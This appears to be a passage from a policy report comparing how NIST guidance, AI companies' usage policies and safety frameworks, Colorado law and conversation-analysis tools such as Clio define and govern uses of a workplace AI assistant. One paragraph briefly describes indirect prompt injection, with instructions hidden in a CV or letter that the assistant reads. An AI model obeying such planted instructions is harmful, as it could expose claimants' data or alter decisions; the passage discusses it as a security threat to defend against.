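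To find the risky uses, an organisation would therefore have to record the field as well as the activity. "Recommendation in recruitment" and "content synthesis in benefit decisions" would be useful entries in a register. This format would also limit the number of entries, because an organisation working in 20 fields could have at most 320 combinations of field and activity, and would probably use far fewer.

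One of the 16 activities, digital assistance, could undo much of this. It means acting as a personal agent that responds to commands and questions and carries out tasks in conversation, with Siri as one example. That describes all five tasks, so an organisation could put everything its staff do with the assistant in this one category without being obviously wrong. Theofanos and colleagues allow an evaluator to focus on the primary activity or consider the whole combination, depending on the purpose of the evaluation.

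They also point out that each activity needs its own measures, and that combining these into one score for a system that does several things is "non-trivial". An assistant that summarises well but ranks applicants badly has no obvious overall grade, so a public body that records it as one unit still has to test the activities separately.

According to NIST's *Human-Centered SI*, updated in October 2026, organisations can use the taxonomy to categorise the ways they use AI, and the researchers are helping government bodies do so. The researchers have also developed a worksheet for collecting use cases from experts, first in financial services and later in manufacturing. Its six parts are the use case, the sector, the direct and indirect users, the intended outcomes, the expected positive and negative impacts, and the measures of success.

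The worksheet would be a good template for a register entry, and a recruiter who filled it in for task 4 would have to name applicants as people the assistant affects. But its first field is the use case, so someone must already have decided what counts as one. NIST's researchers are only beginning to study how and why employees use generative AI at work, and an organisation would need that information to fill in the field for an assistant.

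### Security overlays: the whole assistant as one use case

NIST uses a much broader unit in its work on security. Its Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls, such as giving each user only the access they need. An overlay adapts these controls to a particular technology or situation. In August 2025, NIST published a concept paper proposing AI overlays for five use cases: a generative assistant, predictive AI, a single AI agent, several agents working together, and security controls for AI developers.

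*Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025), a presentation by two NIST specialists, describes the first use case as internal users' use of generative AI to support the business, for example to create summaries or analyse data. It divides this use case by where the model runs (on the organisation's own computers or a supplier's) and by what the model can look up (the organisation's documents, the web or both). This gives six technical arrangements but no division by purpose. All five tasks in the shared example would fall under this use case, and if they ran on the same set-up, the scheme would not distinguish between them.

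This makes more sense for security than for fairness. One threat Pillitteri and Vassilev list is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the assistant reads. An applicant could hide them in a CV, or a stranger in a letter. The organisation needs much the same defences against both, and those defences depend more on what the assistant can read and where it runs than on why an employee opened the document.

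The possible harm still depends on the task. A successful attack on task 5 could expose claimants' medical details or change the advice on a claim, while an attack on a routine letter might do little harm. In a draft outline for the predictive overlay, NIST (2026) assumes that a security failure in any of the AI systems would have a moderate impact, though it plans to revisit this. Unless NIST changes that assumption for the generative overlay, a public body would have to make its own adjustments for the benefits office.

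The outline for predictive AI defines use cases much more narrowly. It covers two business workflows: predicting when equipment will need maintenance, and automating recruitment by scanning CVs, predicting candidates' success and doing the initial screening. The concept paper had proposed four use cases, which NIST reduced to two by letting each workflow cover models on the organisation's own computers as well as a supplier's. Where the model runs therefore no longer separates one use case from another.

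As a result, the council's CV program has its own use case, while a recruiter who does the same job with the assistant is using generative AI for internal support. NIST says organisations can combine overlays if they use different types of AI, so a public body could consult both overlays for task 4.

NIST's 2026 draft *CSF 2.0* quick-start guide on using AI explains how organisations can use AI to apply NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. It treats three jobs as separate use cases: reviewing policies, describing the organisation's current security, and describing the security it wants to have. An employee could do all three with one assistant in an afternoon. The guide's use cases are narrow because it teaches people how to do each job, whereas the overlays protect a technical set-up.

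NIST has not yet published the overlay for generative assistants. It originally hoped to publish a first draft for one use case in late 2025. In January 2026 it planned to release the introductory volume and the predictive overlay for comment by June, follow them with the generative overlay, and finish the whole series in 2027 if resources allowed. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists only the concept paper, the January outline and a change of name on 20 October 2026. NIST added "super intelligence" to the name because of the September executive order but kept the same five use cases.

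### Who decides where a context ends

NIST gives agencies good questions to ask about each context in which they use a system, but no way to tell how many contexts they have. Suppose two benefits agencies buy the same assistant and their staff use it for the same five tasks. The first agency documents one context, "productivity support for office staff", and lists a badly worded letter as the typical harm. The second documents five contexts and records that a claimant could lose their income because of bad advice. Both agencies have one system in their inventories and can say they have documented its purposes and settings.

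NIST deliberately gives organisations this freedom. They may apply the framework "as best suits their needs", according to their resources and capabilities, and can use only some of the subcategories. NIST can't know which differences matter to a particular organisation. A hospital may need to separate clinical from administrative work, and a bank may need to separate advice to customers from advice to staff. A small council with one IT officer could not maintain as many contexts as a federal department, so a fixed rule would be either too detailed for the council or too crude for the department.

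Because NIST's framework is voluntary, organisations also have less reason to manipulate the boundary between use cases. Under the AI Act, a supplier can avoid expensive duties by describing its product narrowly. Merging two contexts under NIST's framework brings no such exemption, so an organisation can choose the division that helps it find problems.

The drawback is that nobody can compare the two agencies. To an outsider, the second appears to have the more dangerous assistant because it described its uses more honestly. The first may also report better test results, since it tested only letters and summaries. A legislator could not find out how many agencies use assistants in benefit decisions by counting their documented contexts. Pillitteri and Vassilev acknowledge a similar weakness in cybersecurity guidelines for AI. They describe these as "often very high-level" and see a need for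 guidelines that people can assess consistently.

The case for flexibility is convincing when an organisation uses the framework to manage its own risks. It is much weaker when the organisation shows its results to a customer, an auditor or the public, who need to know what it counted. NIST's guidance can be voluntary and still include a precise default, as the taxonomy does with its 16 definitions. An organisation that departed from the default could explain why.

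NIST already has most of what it would need to define a single use case. Theofanos and colleagues adopt an international standard's definition of a context of use as a combination of users, goals and tasks, resources, and environment. A default rule could treat a use as a new context when one of these changes materially. Recruiters and benefits officers have different goals, so the rule would separate tasks 4 and 5 from each other and from ordinary drafting.

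The rule would also have to account for the people a decision affects. The standard's definition of users includes those who operate a system, use its output or support it, but a rejected applicant does none of these. If NIST added affected people, as MAP 1.1 already does, summarising a claimant's file would count as a different context from summarising a transport study, even if the same official did both. NIST would still have to say how large a difference counts as material, or a letter about parking and a letter about pensions would need separate entries.

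## AI companies' policies: permitted uses, and models judged by capability

Companies that make general-purpose assistants govern them through two kinds of document. Usage policies set out what customers may do with the models, while safety frameworks set out which safeguards a model needs, across all its uses, once it reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. Only usage policies cover ranking job applicants and deciding benefit claims. The largest companies allow both uses if a person checks the result, but they can rarely tell whether anyone has.

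NIST lets each organisation decide where one context of use ends and the next begins. A company such as Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has to define these boundaries more clearly, because it writes one policy for students, hospitals and government departments and knows little about how any of them work.

### Banned uses and uses with conditions

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) all ban child sexual abuse material, fraud, malicious hacking and support for terrorism. Their other rules differ. Anthropic's standard policy bars police from using Claude to suggest whom to investigate or arrest, while OpenAI allows law enforcement uses that it has reviewed and approved.

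All three companies also name sensitive areas in which customers may use AI only if a person is involved. Anthropic's rules are the most detailed. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. It applies to recommendations about individuals in 11 areas, including legal and medical advice, credit, housing, employment and public benefits. Before anyone acts on such a recommendation or passes it on as advice, a person with the authority to change it must "meaningfully review" it. The reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate it, and a licence if the law requires one for the work. The individual concerned must also be told that AI helped to produce the advice or decision.

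| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of current version | November 2026 | November 2026 | December 2024 |
| What the condition applies to | A recommendation about an individual in one of 11 areas | Automation of steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to services | Automated decisions with a material detrimental impact on individual rights |
| What a person must do | Review the recommendation, with the competence and authority to change it | Review, not defined further | Supervise, not defined further |
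| Duty to tell the affected person | Yes | None in this policy | None in this policy |

The second row matters most for an assistant. OpenAI's and Google's conditions apply to automation, so a recruiter who gets a ranking from ChatGPT and personally invites the top ten without reading any applications could argue that nothing was automated. The same recruiter would breach Anthropic's conditions, which apply to the recommendation.

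OpenAI also bans evaluating or classifying people based on their social behaviour or personal traits, including profiling, and this rule may apply to recruitment. Ranking applicants by their qualifications is probably acceptable, but asking a model which applicants seem most loyal or agreeable may not be, even if a recruiter reviews the answer. The policy does not define the boundary between skills and personal traits.

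OpenAI's rule on professional advice depends on who is asking. It bars anyone from building or offering a tool that gives others tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. A tenant can therefore ask ChatGPT about an eviction notice, but a firm that sells tenants a chatbot for the same purpose may need to involve a lawyer, even if the question and answer are identical.

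### The business customer or the end user

Anthropic's conditions bind anyone who submits inputs to its products, including people who use Claude directly, businesses that build products on it, and the end users of those products. If a software firm built the public body's assistant on Claude, the conditions would bind the firm, the public body and the recruiter, and the policy does not divide the work among them.

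In practice, the software firm, the public body and the recruiter could each do only part of what Anthropic's policy requires. The software firm could add a reminder to check the output. The public body could train its recruiters and put a notice about AI in its letters to applicants. Only the recruiter could read the applications. A recruiter who has never heard of the policy is unlikely to meet its conditions unless the public body has turned them into instructions for staff.

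Under the policy, the qualified reviewer "remains responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness" of what the organisation delivers or decides. This responsibility is much narrower than in the Australian policy, where an owner answers for a use case over its whole life. A recruiter who reviews one ranking of applicants answers for that ranking, but nobody has to check whether the assistant has favoured the same kind of applicant all year.

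In a 2025 update, Anthropic explained that these conditions applied only when consumers received the model's output, not to dealings between businesses. This left it unclear whether they covered a ranking that only a recruiter would see. The current policy no longer contains that limit and explicitly lists the ranking of candidates, so it clearly covers an employer's internal shortlist.

OpenAI's and Google's policies also bind whoever uses the service, without naming a responsible person. OpenAI's exceptions come closest to a use-case entry. OpenAI may allow a partner to do something its policy otherwise restricts, after considering the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. The permission covers only that partner, use and set of conditions. Anthropic may also agree on different restrictions in its contracts with government customers. A public body therefore has to read its own contract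 as well as the published policy.

### What the company can see

OpenAI once asked developers to tell it what they were building. According to its changelog, it added detailed case-by-case requirements to its "Use case guidelines" in March 2021, and a year later reorganised them around a review of each application. From October 2022, developers no longer had to wait for approval. On 9 November 2022, OpenAI stopped requiring them to register their applications and turned to automated and manual monitoring. Three weeks later it released ChatGPT, which a register of applications would have listed as a single entry, however many things people used it for.

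Companies now enforce their policies on units smaller than a use case. A filter can block a single message or answer. A conversation can show a purpose that no single message reveals, and repeated violations can lead a company to restrict an account. Anthropic may warn users or slow, limit or end their access. It notes that a blocked output does not by itself mean that someone has broken the rules. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, describes automated systems combined with human review, notices to users, restrictions for repeated violations and a right of appeal.

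These methods suit bans better than conditions. A request for working malware is itself evidence of a violation. But a recruiter who pastes in forty applications and asks for the best ten produces the same conversation whether or not they read all forty. Any review takes place outside the assistant, as does any letter telling an applicant that AI was involved. None of the three policies requires ordinary customers to report their reviews or keep a record of them. Google's examples of what it looks for include fraud, attempts to get around its safety protections and sexual images made without consent, but not decisions made without supervision.

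The conditions still have some effect. A public body's lawyers may read them before signing, and a company that learns of a breach from a complaint or a newspaper has a reason to act. To check more closely, the company would need to know how officials handled particular claimants' files, and most governments would not want to share that with a supplier.

Enforcement against an account can also be too broad. If the public body's 10,000 employees share one account and the company suspends it over what a few recruiters did, everyone loses the assistant, as child protection staff in Victoria lost ChatGPT.

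### How companies judge a model by its capabilities

A safety framework starts from a possible catastrophe and works back to the ability a model would need to contribute to it. For example, one threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) is whether a model could give someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical weapon than the tools available in 2021.

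The company then tests the model for that ability. Testers may ask it expert questions, compare how well people perform a task with and without its help, or have it try to break into a simulated computer network. They often test a version without its usual refusals, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. No single score is decisive, so specialists weigh the results and senior managers decide whether the model has reached the threshold.

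Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at the "High" capability level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. Some safeguards protect the model from theft, since a thief could run it without restrictions. Others, such as filters and monitoring, make it harder for customers to misuse the model.

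Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it looks for early warning signs that a model is approaching one of these levels, so that it has time to prepare the safeguards. Without early warning, a company could discover a dangerous ability only after training the model and perhaps starting to use it internally.

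The frameworks cover similar dangers. Anthropic says its thresholds cover the production of chemical and biological weapons, automated research in key fields such as AI development, and misaligned AI systems (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings. It deals with cyberattacks in a separate compliance framework. OpenAI's 2025 thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that can improve itself. Google DeepMind's cover these areas and harmful manipulation.

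A company can choose whether to judge a danger such as manipulation by what a model is able to do or by how customers use it. OpenAI used to test models for their ability to persuade people. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework and left it to other measures, including the usage policy, which bans political campaigning and election interference. OpenAI now treats manipulation mainly as a question of how customers use a model after release, while at Google DeepMind a model's ability to manipulate people can affect whether the company releases it.

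The companies wrote these frameworks themselves and can change them. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a clause in OpenAI's revised framework that lets the company change its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker protections. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, called this a sign that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". OpenAI promised to announce any such change publicly, but its judgment of whether a model is safe enough to release could still depend partly on what a competitor has done.

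### Why unfair hiring does not reach a threshold

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm to a rejected job applicant or a claimant who loses an income is far below that threshold. OpenAI also looked for risks that were new compared with 2021 and whose effects would be sudden or impossible to repair. Unfair hiring is much older than AI, and an employer can in principle reconsider a rejected applicant.

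Small harms can add up, however, when thousands of employers use the same slightly biased model. No framework threshold measures the total.

One defence of the narrow scope is that fairness depends on the job, and Anthropic cannot know which qualifications a particular hospital needs. The frameworks would also be much weaker if every kind of harm could delay a release, because companies would be tempted to lower all the thresholds.

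But an AI company can measure part of the problem in the model by giving it pairs of CVs that differ only in the name and checking whether it ranks them differently. Companies do run some tests for bias and publish results, but a poor result does not trigger the safeguards in a safety framework. That leaves the employer to find the bias, although it sees only its own applicants and may have too few to notice a pattern.

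### A pause that applies to every use

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, the most advanced ones. The pause shows how a company acts when it makes decisions about whole models rather than particular uses. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the aim is to let safety and security measures keep up with development. The company is waiting in particular for better filters against misuse.

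The pause applies to all uses alike. The public body in the shared example could keep its current assistant but could not move to a new frontier model from Anthropic, even if its staff wanted it only for letters. Anthropic has no way to release the model for letters alone; if it did, the pause would be excessive. The nearest alternative is a limited release to chosen customers, which requires the company to judge each one.

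Anthropic also delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard of safety and not to any specific incident. That model has no users or intended purpose yet, so it could not appear in an inventory of use cases, but a rule about models could already apply to it.

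Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build it. Whether someone can misuse a system to make a biological weapon, for example, depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. The argument is weaker for hiring, where much depends on how the employer uses the system's answer.

The two units also depend on each other. The filters that Anthropic wants to improve check individual users' requests and the model's responses, but their quality determines when the company will release an entire model. If filters could reliably separate legitimate biology from weapons research, the company could release a more capable model with less risk. No filter could do the same for hiring, because the company permits the request and cannot see the review.

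Amodei would like governments to adopt part of this approach. His proposals include blocking companies from training or deploying models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, Ortutay reports. The thresholds would then bind companies that have no framework or are willing to weaken theirs.

### Colorado's exclusion for chatbots with a usage policy

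Legislators can also use a company's policy to decide which products a law covers. In the US, the Colorado General Assembly (2024) passed a law on high-risk AI systems that made an exception for chatbots. The exception covered technology that provides information and answers questions in natural language, if it was subject to an "accepted use policy" that banned discriminatory or harmful content. It did not apply if the chatbot made a consequential decision, such as one about a job, or was a substantial factor in making it.

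The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, suggested that this might be a way to encourage ethical conduct without direct regulation. The incentive was weak, since most large AI companies already banned many kinds of harmful content. The wording also required companies only to have a policy, not to enforce it.

The exception never applied to anyone, because the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original was due to take effect (law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026). The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies from 1 January 2027 and covers automated technology that materially influences consequential decisions in areas such as employment, housing, credit and public benefits.

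The new exception for chatbots applies only if nobody has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended the technology for use in a consequential decision. The technology must also be subject to an acceptable use policy that prohibits using its output in such decisions. In 2024 the policy had to ban a kind of content rather than a use. The condition about marketing resembles the European Commission's draft view that a disclaimer alone is not enough.

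Lawyers expect the exception to be broad. ZwillGen, a law firm, thinks most general-purpose chatbots will qualify if they are properly configured and governed. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide, concludes that the law excludes common uses of ChatGPT and Claude unless people specifically use them to make decisions in the covered areas.

However, the companies' policies do not fit the second condition well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all allow customers to use AI in decisions about jobs and benefits as long as a person is involved. Read literally, a policy that permits a use with human review does not prohibit it. An employer might meet the condition with its own ban, since the bill does not specify who must write the policy, but it is uncertain whether a court would accept a staff handbook for this purpose.

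The chatbot exception makes little difference for harmless tasks, because the duties apply only to technology that materially influences a consequential decision, and a separate exception covers tools used solely to summarise, draft or organise information for human review. An employer would need the chatbot exception mainly when a recruiter had used the assistant to rank applicants despite a ban. But that recruiter is arguably "a person" who intended the technology for a consequential decision, in which case the exception would not apply.

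The employer would then have to notify applicants that it uses the technology. After a rejection, it would have 30 days to explain the technology's role, and it would have to offer human review on request, to the extent commercially reasonable. The supplier would have to give the employer documentation only if the assistant had been marketed, configured, contracted or licensed for such decisions. A usage policy that bans use in hiring could therefore relieve the supplier of this duty even when the employer's duties remain.

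The law's meaning for a public body is less clear, because it applies to those "doing business in Colorado" but lists public benefits among its areas. The state attorney general may settle some of the details. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office filed draft rules in August 2026 and must adopt final rules before 1 January 2027.

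### Tasks 4 and 5 under Anthropic's policy

If the assistant in the shared example runs on Claude and the public body has no special contract with Anthropic, only the general bans apply to summarising reports, drafting letters and writing code. Tasks 4 and 5 are on the list of high-risk areas.

**Task 4.** When a recruiter asks for the best ten of forty applications, the answer is a high-risk recommendation under Anthropic's policy. Someone qualified must review it before the public body acts on it, and the applicants must be told that AI was involved. Anthropic does not specify how much reading a meaningful review requires. The ranking also affects the other thirty applicants, and checking only the top ten would do little for them. Under the US personnel agency's advice, a thorough review can take the ranking out of the high-impact class, but under Anthropic's policy it remains high-risk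 however carefully the recruiter reviews it, and applicants must still be told.

**Task 5.** A benefits officer asks an AI assistant whether to refuse a claim. If the assistant recommends granting it in full, the officer may act on that without a review where the law permits, because Anthropic waives the review for public benefits when the outcome is wholly favourable. If the assistant recommends a refusal or a reduced amount, a qualified person has to review the recommendation and the claimant has to be told about the AI. The conditions depend on the assistant's answer, so the officer cannot know which apply when asking the question. These rules require more safeguards when the claimant has most to lose, but they do not catch claims that the assistant wrongly approves.

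If the same officer asks whether to refer the claimant for a criminal fraud investigation, the assistant may be suggesting a decision in a law enforcement process, which Anthropic prohibits even with human review. The officer could move from a permitted use to a prohibited one by adding a sentence to the prompt.

The public body does not have to decide how many use cases it has, because the conditions apply to each recommendation separately. Two hundred recruiters do not need separate entries, and the conditions cover unforeseen uses from the first prompt. But the public body could follow the policy fully and still have no list of where its staff use the assistant in decisions.

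Anthropic's exclusions also leave a way around the conditions, which do not apply to internal research, summaries or analysis that is "not the ultimate High-risk AI Recommendation delivered". An officer could ask for the weaknesses in a claim, refuse the claim because of them, and describe the answer as internal analysis. The policy also does not require anyone to review a file summary or notify the claimant, even if an omission from the summary leads directly to the refusal.

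## Identifying use cases from records of use

A public body can also find out what its staff use an assistant for by analysing what they have already typed. AI companies do this on a large scale with software that summarises conversations, groups similar ones and names each group, for example "drafting letters". Nobody has to declare a use in advance, so the method can reveal uses that an IT department never thought of. But companies drop small groups to protect privacy, so the results can omit a rare use, such as ranking job applicants, even if it carries the most risk.

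### From conversations to named groups

Anthropic built one of the best-documented systems of this kind, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in *Clio*. It works in five steps:

1. **Summarise.** A model reads each conversation and writes a short answer to a question, such as what the user wanted, leaving out names and other private details.
2. **Group.** Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and puts summaries with similar numbers together.
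3. **Drop small groups.** Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. **Name.** A model reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining group and writes a title and a description, again without private details.
5. **Check.** A model reads the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

Clio then arranges the groups in levels. In one example from a public dataset, someone asked for a caption for a video about small-business marketing. Clio put the request in a group for writing social media captions. That group was part of a larger one for social media content, which was part of one for digital marketing. An analyst can explore these levels without opening a conversation.

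Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it assigned 94% to the right one of 20 broad categories. It categorized 84% correctly in a second set about harmful topics. They also checked 200 real summaries by hand and judged 96% of them accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations sometimes left out some of the user's requests. If a benefits officer asked for help with five letters and then for advice on a claim, the summary might omit one of those requests. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes. The method is also cheap, at an estimated cost in 2024 of about $49 for 100,000 conversations.

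Clio cannot determine how many uses there are. The analyst sets the number of groups, and Tamkin and colleagues describe conversations as a continuum rather than well-separated clusters. In their cost estimate, 100,000 conversations are sorted into 1,000 small groups, 100 medium ones and 10 large ones. A public body could therefore report 10 use cases or 1,000 from the same records.

The groups also depend on what the model is asked in the first step. Asking what the task is may put a summary of a transport study in the same group as a summary of a claimant's medical file. Asking whom a wrong answer could harm should separate them, which would be more useful for a risk register.

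### What workplace records show

The first published Clio results covered a million conversations on the free and individual paid versions of Claude. Web and mobile app development was the largest category, at over 10% of conversations. The results left out business customers, so they would not have covered an assistant like the one in the shared example. Anthropic has since published several editions of its Economic Index, which uses records of conversations to study the tasks and occupations for which people use Claude. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) cites editions up to June 2026.

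Consumer records are a poor guide to office use. Only 27% of ChatGPT use was for work, according to *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study cited in *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Counts and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, put the figure for Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat at between 82% and 89%. Writing was the most common work use of both products.

Two 2026 studies give a better picture of workplace assistants:

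| | Copilot Chat (Counts and colleagues) | ChatGPT Enterprise (Chatterji and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 175,274 prompts and, separately, 105,000 conversations, from February 2026 | 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations, six months after each adopted the product |
| Method | A model classified the user's intent in one set and the work activities in the other | A model put each message in one of 60 task categories |
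| Main uses | Seeking information and refining text, together almost 60% of prompts | Documentation or technical writing, by more than half of weekly users |
| Nearest category to ranking applicants | "Perform recruiting or hiring activities", with a share that rounds to 0.00 | None for selecting staff; the nearest cover careers and job searches |

Counts and colleagues also break down the prompts by occupation. Among government and public administration staff, 34% of prompts were for refining text, 29% for seeking information, 13% for generating content and 5% for summarising. The figures for human resources staff were almost the same, at 31%, 28%, 12% and 4%. Like most of the US checklist, these categories describe operations on text, so they cannot show whether anyone used Copilot to choose between job candidates, even though hiring is a central part of human resources work.

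The ChatGPT study has a similar gap. Chatterji and colleagues used job titles to identify recruiters among the users, but their list of tasks has no category for comparing applicants. A recruiter's message asking for help with this would have to go into a category meant for something else.

Both companies sell the products they studied. Their studies set out to measure how customers adopt AI, and they do this well. A regulator could learn from them that government offices use AI far more for editing text than for programming, but not how many offices use an assistant in decisions about people.

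### How a risky use can disappear

The shared example shows what happens when a minimum group size meets a rare task. Suppose the 10,000 employees have 200,000 conversations with the assistant in a month. An analyst takes a random 10% of them and drops every group with fewer than 50 conversations. That minimum is an example given in *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of extracting private information from summaries like Clio's. The other numbers are invented:

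| Task | Conversations in the month | Expected in the sample | In the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Summarise reports | 80,000 | 8,000 | Yes |
| 2. Draft letters | 90,000 | 9,000 | Yes |
| 3. Write code | 29,500 | 2,950 | Yes |
| 4. Rank job applicants | 300 | 30 | No |
| 5. Get advice on refusing benefit claims | 200 | 20 | No |

The results would cover 99.75% of the sampled conversations but miss the two tasks that most need safeguards. If each ranking involved forty applications, the missed conversations for task 4 would include 12,000 applications a month.

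Analysing all 200,000 conversations would bring both tasks above 50, but Clio also requires a minimum number of accounts. Suppose that minimum is 25, and that 60 benefits officers asked for advice on claims while 15 recruiters did all the rankings. Task 5 would now appear, but task 4 would still be missing. A small team can make decisions about thousands of people, so the number of users is a poor guide to the number of people affected.

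The rankings could also end up in a larger group with a harmless name. Many employees may ask the assistant to improve their own CVs, and a model could reasonably call the combined group "help with CVs and job applications". Tamkin and colleagues found a different error in Anthropic's safety filters, which often wrongly flagged requests for advice on CVs and job applications, possibly because these contain so much personal information.

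The Microsoft study, which uses real data, comes close to the same problem. Counts and colleagues removed work activities that made up less than 0.05% of the total, in case the software had detected them by mistake. Task 4 makes up 0.15% of the invented conversations, so it would pass that test and then appear in their table as 0.00. This is harmless in a study of popular uses, but a risk register needs to emphasize rare ones.

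Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, even when the consequences could be serious. One remedy is to select conversations before grouping them. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had a model pick out conversations about US politics and voting, then ran Clio on those. A public body could likewise select every conversation that mentions an applicant or a claimant. Tasks 4 and 5 would make up a large share of those conversations, although small teams might still have fewer than the minimum number of accounts.

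This remedy works only for risks that somebody has already thought of, whereas records are useful partly because they can reveal unexpected uses. A public body would do better to run both a targeted search for uses it already considers high-risk and an open search for uses it has not anticipated.

Even then, a group of conversations does not fully settle what counts as one use case. The analyst chooses its boundary, and nobody is responsible for the group. It appears only after enough people have used the model for the same thing, so recruiters, for example, will have ranked many applicants before anyone can assess that use. Records therefore cannot replace the assessment that the EU and Australian rules require before deployment.

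But they can show when scattered prompts have become a practice. Clio once revealed many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the company investigated, found coordinated abuse and removed the accounts. In the shared example, a similar analysis could show that half the recruiters had begun using nearly the same ranking prompt. Under the AI Act, this could help establish when misuse by a few employees became a use the organisation had adopted.

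### The same topic, a different decision

The US high-impact test depends on how closely an official reviews the assistant's output, which a conversation does not show. Suppose two benefits officers ask for the weaknesses in a claim, and one then checks the file while the other refuses the claim without checking. Their conversations are identical, so any system that groups conversations by content will give them the same label.

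Categories that mention decisions don't solve this. Counts and colleagues found that "Making Decisions and Solving Problems" was among the most common activities for which people used Copilot, but the category is too broad to distinguish a decision about a person's income from one about a faulty printer. They also had a model judge whether each activity was completed in the conversation, but people may not use a complete answer. Chatterji and colleagues state that their task labels do not measure the work that people later produce.

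To find out whether an officer relied on the assistant, a public body would have to connect the conversation to the claim. It could compare the assistant's advice with the decision and check whether the officer opened the file in between. If officers followed the advice in 98% of cases, usually within a minute, that would be good evidence that they were not reviewing it. The same kind of information would help test an argument that a ranking of job applicants is low-risk because people review it. But collecting it would mean recording what each official does all day in much more detail.

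### Privacy and the monitoring of staff

The first objection to such analysis is that it may expose private information. Clio's output is free text, so Tamkin and colleagues could not easily apply the mathematical guarantees that protect ordinary statistics. They instead use several imperfect safeguards in sequence. When they audited an analysis of 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final groups. They concede that the safeguards could all fail on the same text, and that a summary could reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying anyone in it. Anthropic responds by repeating the audits and using newer models as they appear. Research such as *CLIOPATRA* is useful because an attack by outsiders is stronger evidence than an audit by the company that built the system.

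Tamkin and colleagues also acknowledge that people may find Clio invasive and that someone could misuse it to violate civil liberties. They respond that Anthropic restricts access, keeps only the data it needs and has published how Clio works, and that the public benefits from knowing how people use AI. Publishing how Clio works is a fair response to concerns about secrecy, but it does not let users choose whether their conversations are analyzed.

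These objections are stronger when an employer does the analysis, because an employer can discipline or dismiss someone, whereas Anthropic can suspend an account. Staff may ask an assistant about an illness, a dispute with a manager or something they feel they should already know. If they think managers will read these questions, they may move to a private account on their phone, which would make the employer's records less complete and might make claimants' data less safe.

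An employer can reduce these problems by telling staff in advance what it will analyse, keeping the results away from line managers and using them to open register entries rather than disciplinary cases. The analysis could also help job applicants and claimants, because the records may contain the only evidence that an assistant treated them wrongly. But the records also hold applicants' CVs and claimants' medical details, which they never agreed to let a second AI system read.

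A minimum group size low enough to reveal how a team of 15 recruiters uses the model also makes the recruiters easy to identify. Anthropic deals with this by running Clio in two ways. For research, it applies all the safeguards. For safety investigations, it removes the minimum sizes and the final check, and a small number of authorised employees can trace results to accounts. A public body could do the same, with a small team that searches for a short, published list of high-risk uses and gives managers only totals. This would still be surveillance of staff, but limited to decisions in which other people have much to lose.

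### Traces in public documents

People outside an organisation usually cannot see its records. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) instead looked for AI-written text in documents that governments publish. They collected 3,068 documents from ten US and Chinese sources and ran them through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. Documents from 2021, before ChatGPT, served as a baseline and scored close to zero. By 2026, four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI writing. On average, Pangram flagged about 5% of the text in the US sources and 7% in the Chinese ones.

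Among the US sources, the highest score was 10%, for *Military Review*, an army journal. This score is useful because the US inventory leaves out the Department of Defense. But many of the journal's authors are individual officers and researchers, so the result may reflect how they write essays more than how the army works. Some 2026 samples were tiny, with 13 documents from the defence research agency DARPA and five from the White House science office. Atkinson and O'Bryan, whose funders include Pangram, recommend using the scores to decide where to look more closely, and warn against confident claims about single documents.

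The method needs no cooperation from the government, so a journalist could repeat it every month. But it cannot distinguish drafting from editing or summarising, and careful rewriting can prevent detection. In the shared example, it might detect the assistant's use in a published report. It would find nothing for task 4, because a ranking of applicants is never published, and very little for task 5, because letters refusing benefits are private.

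### Sorting the uses an organisation already knows about

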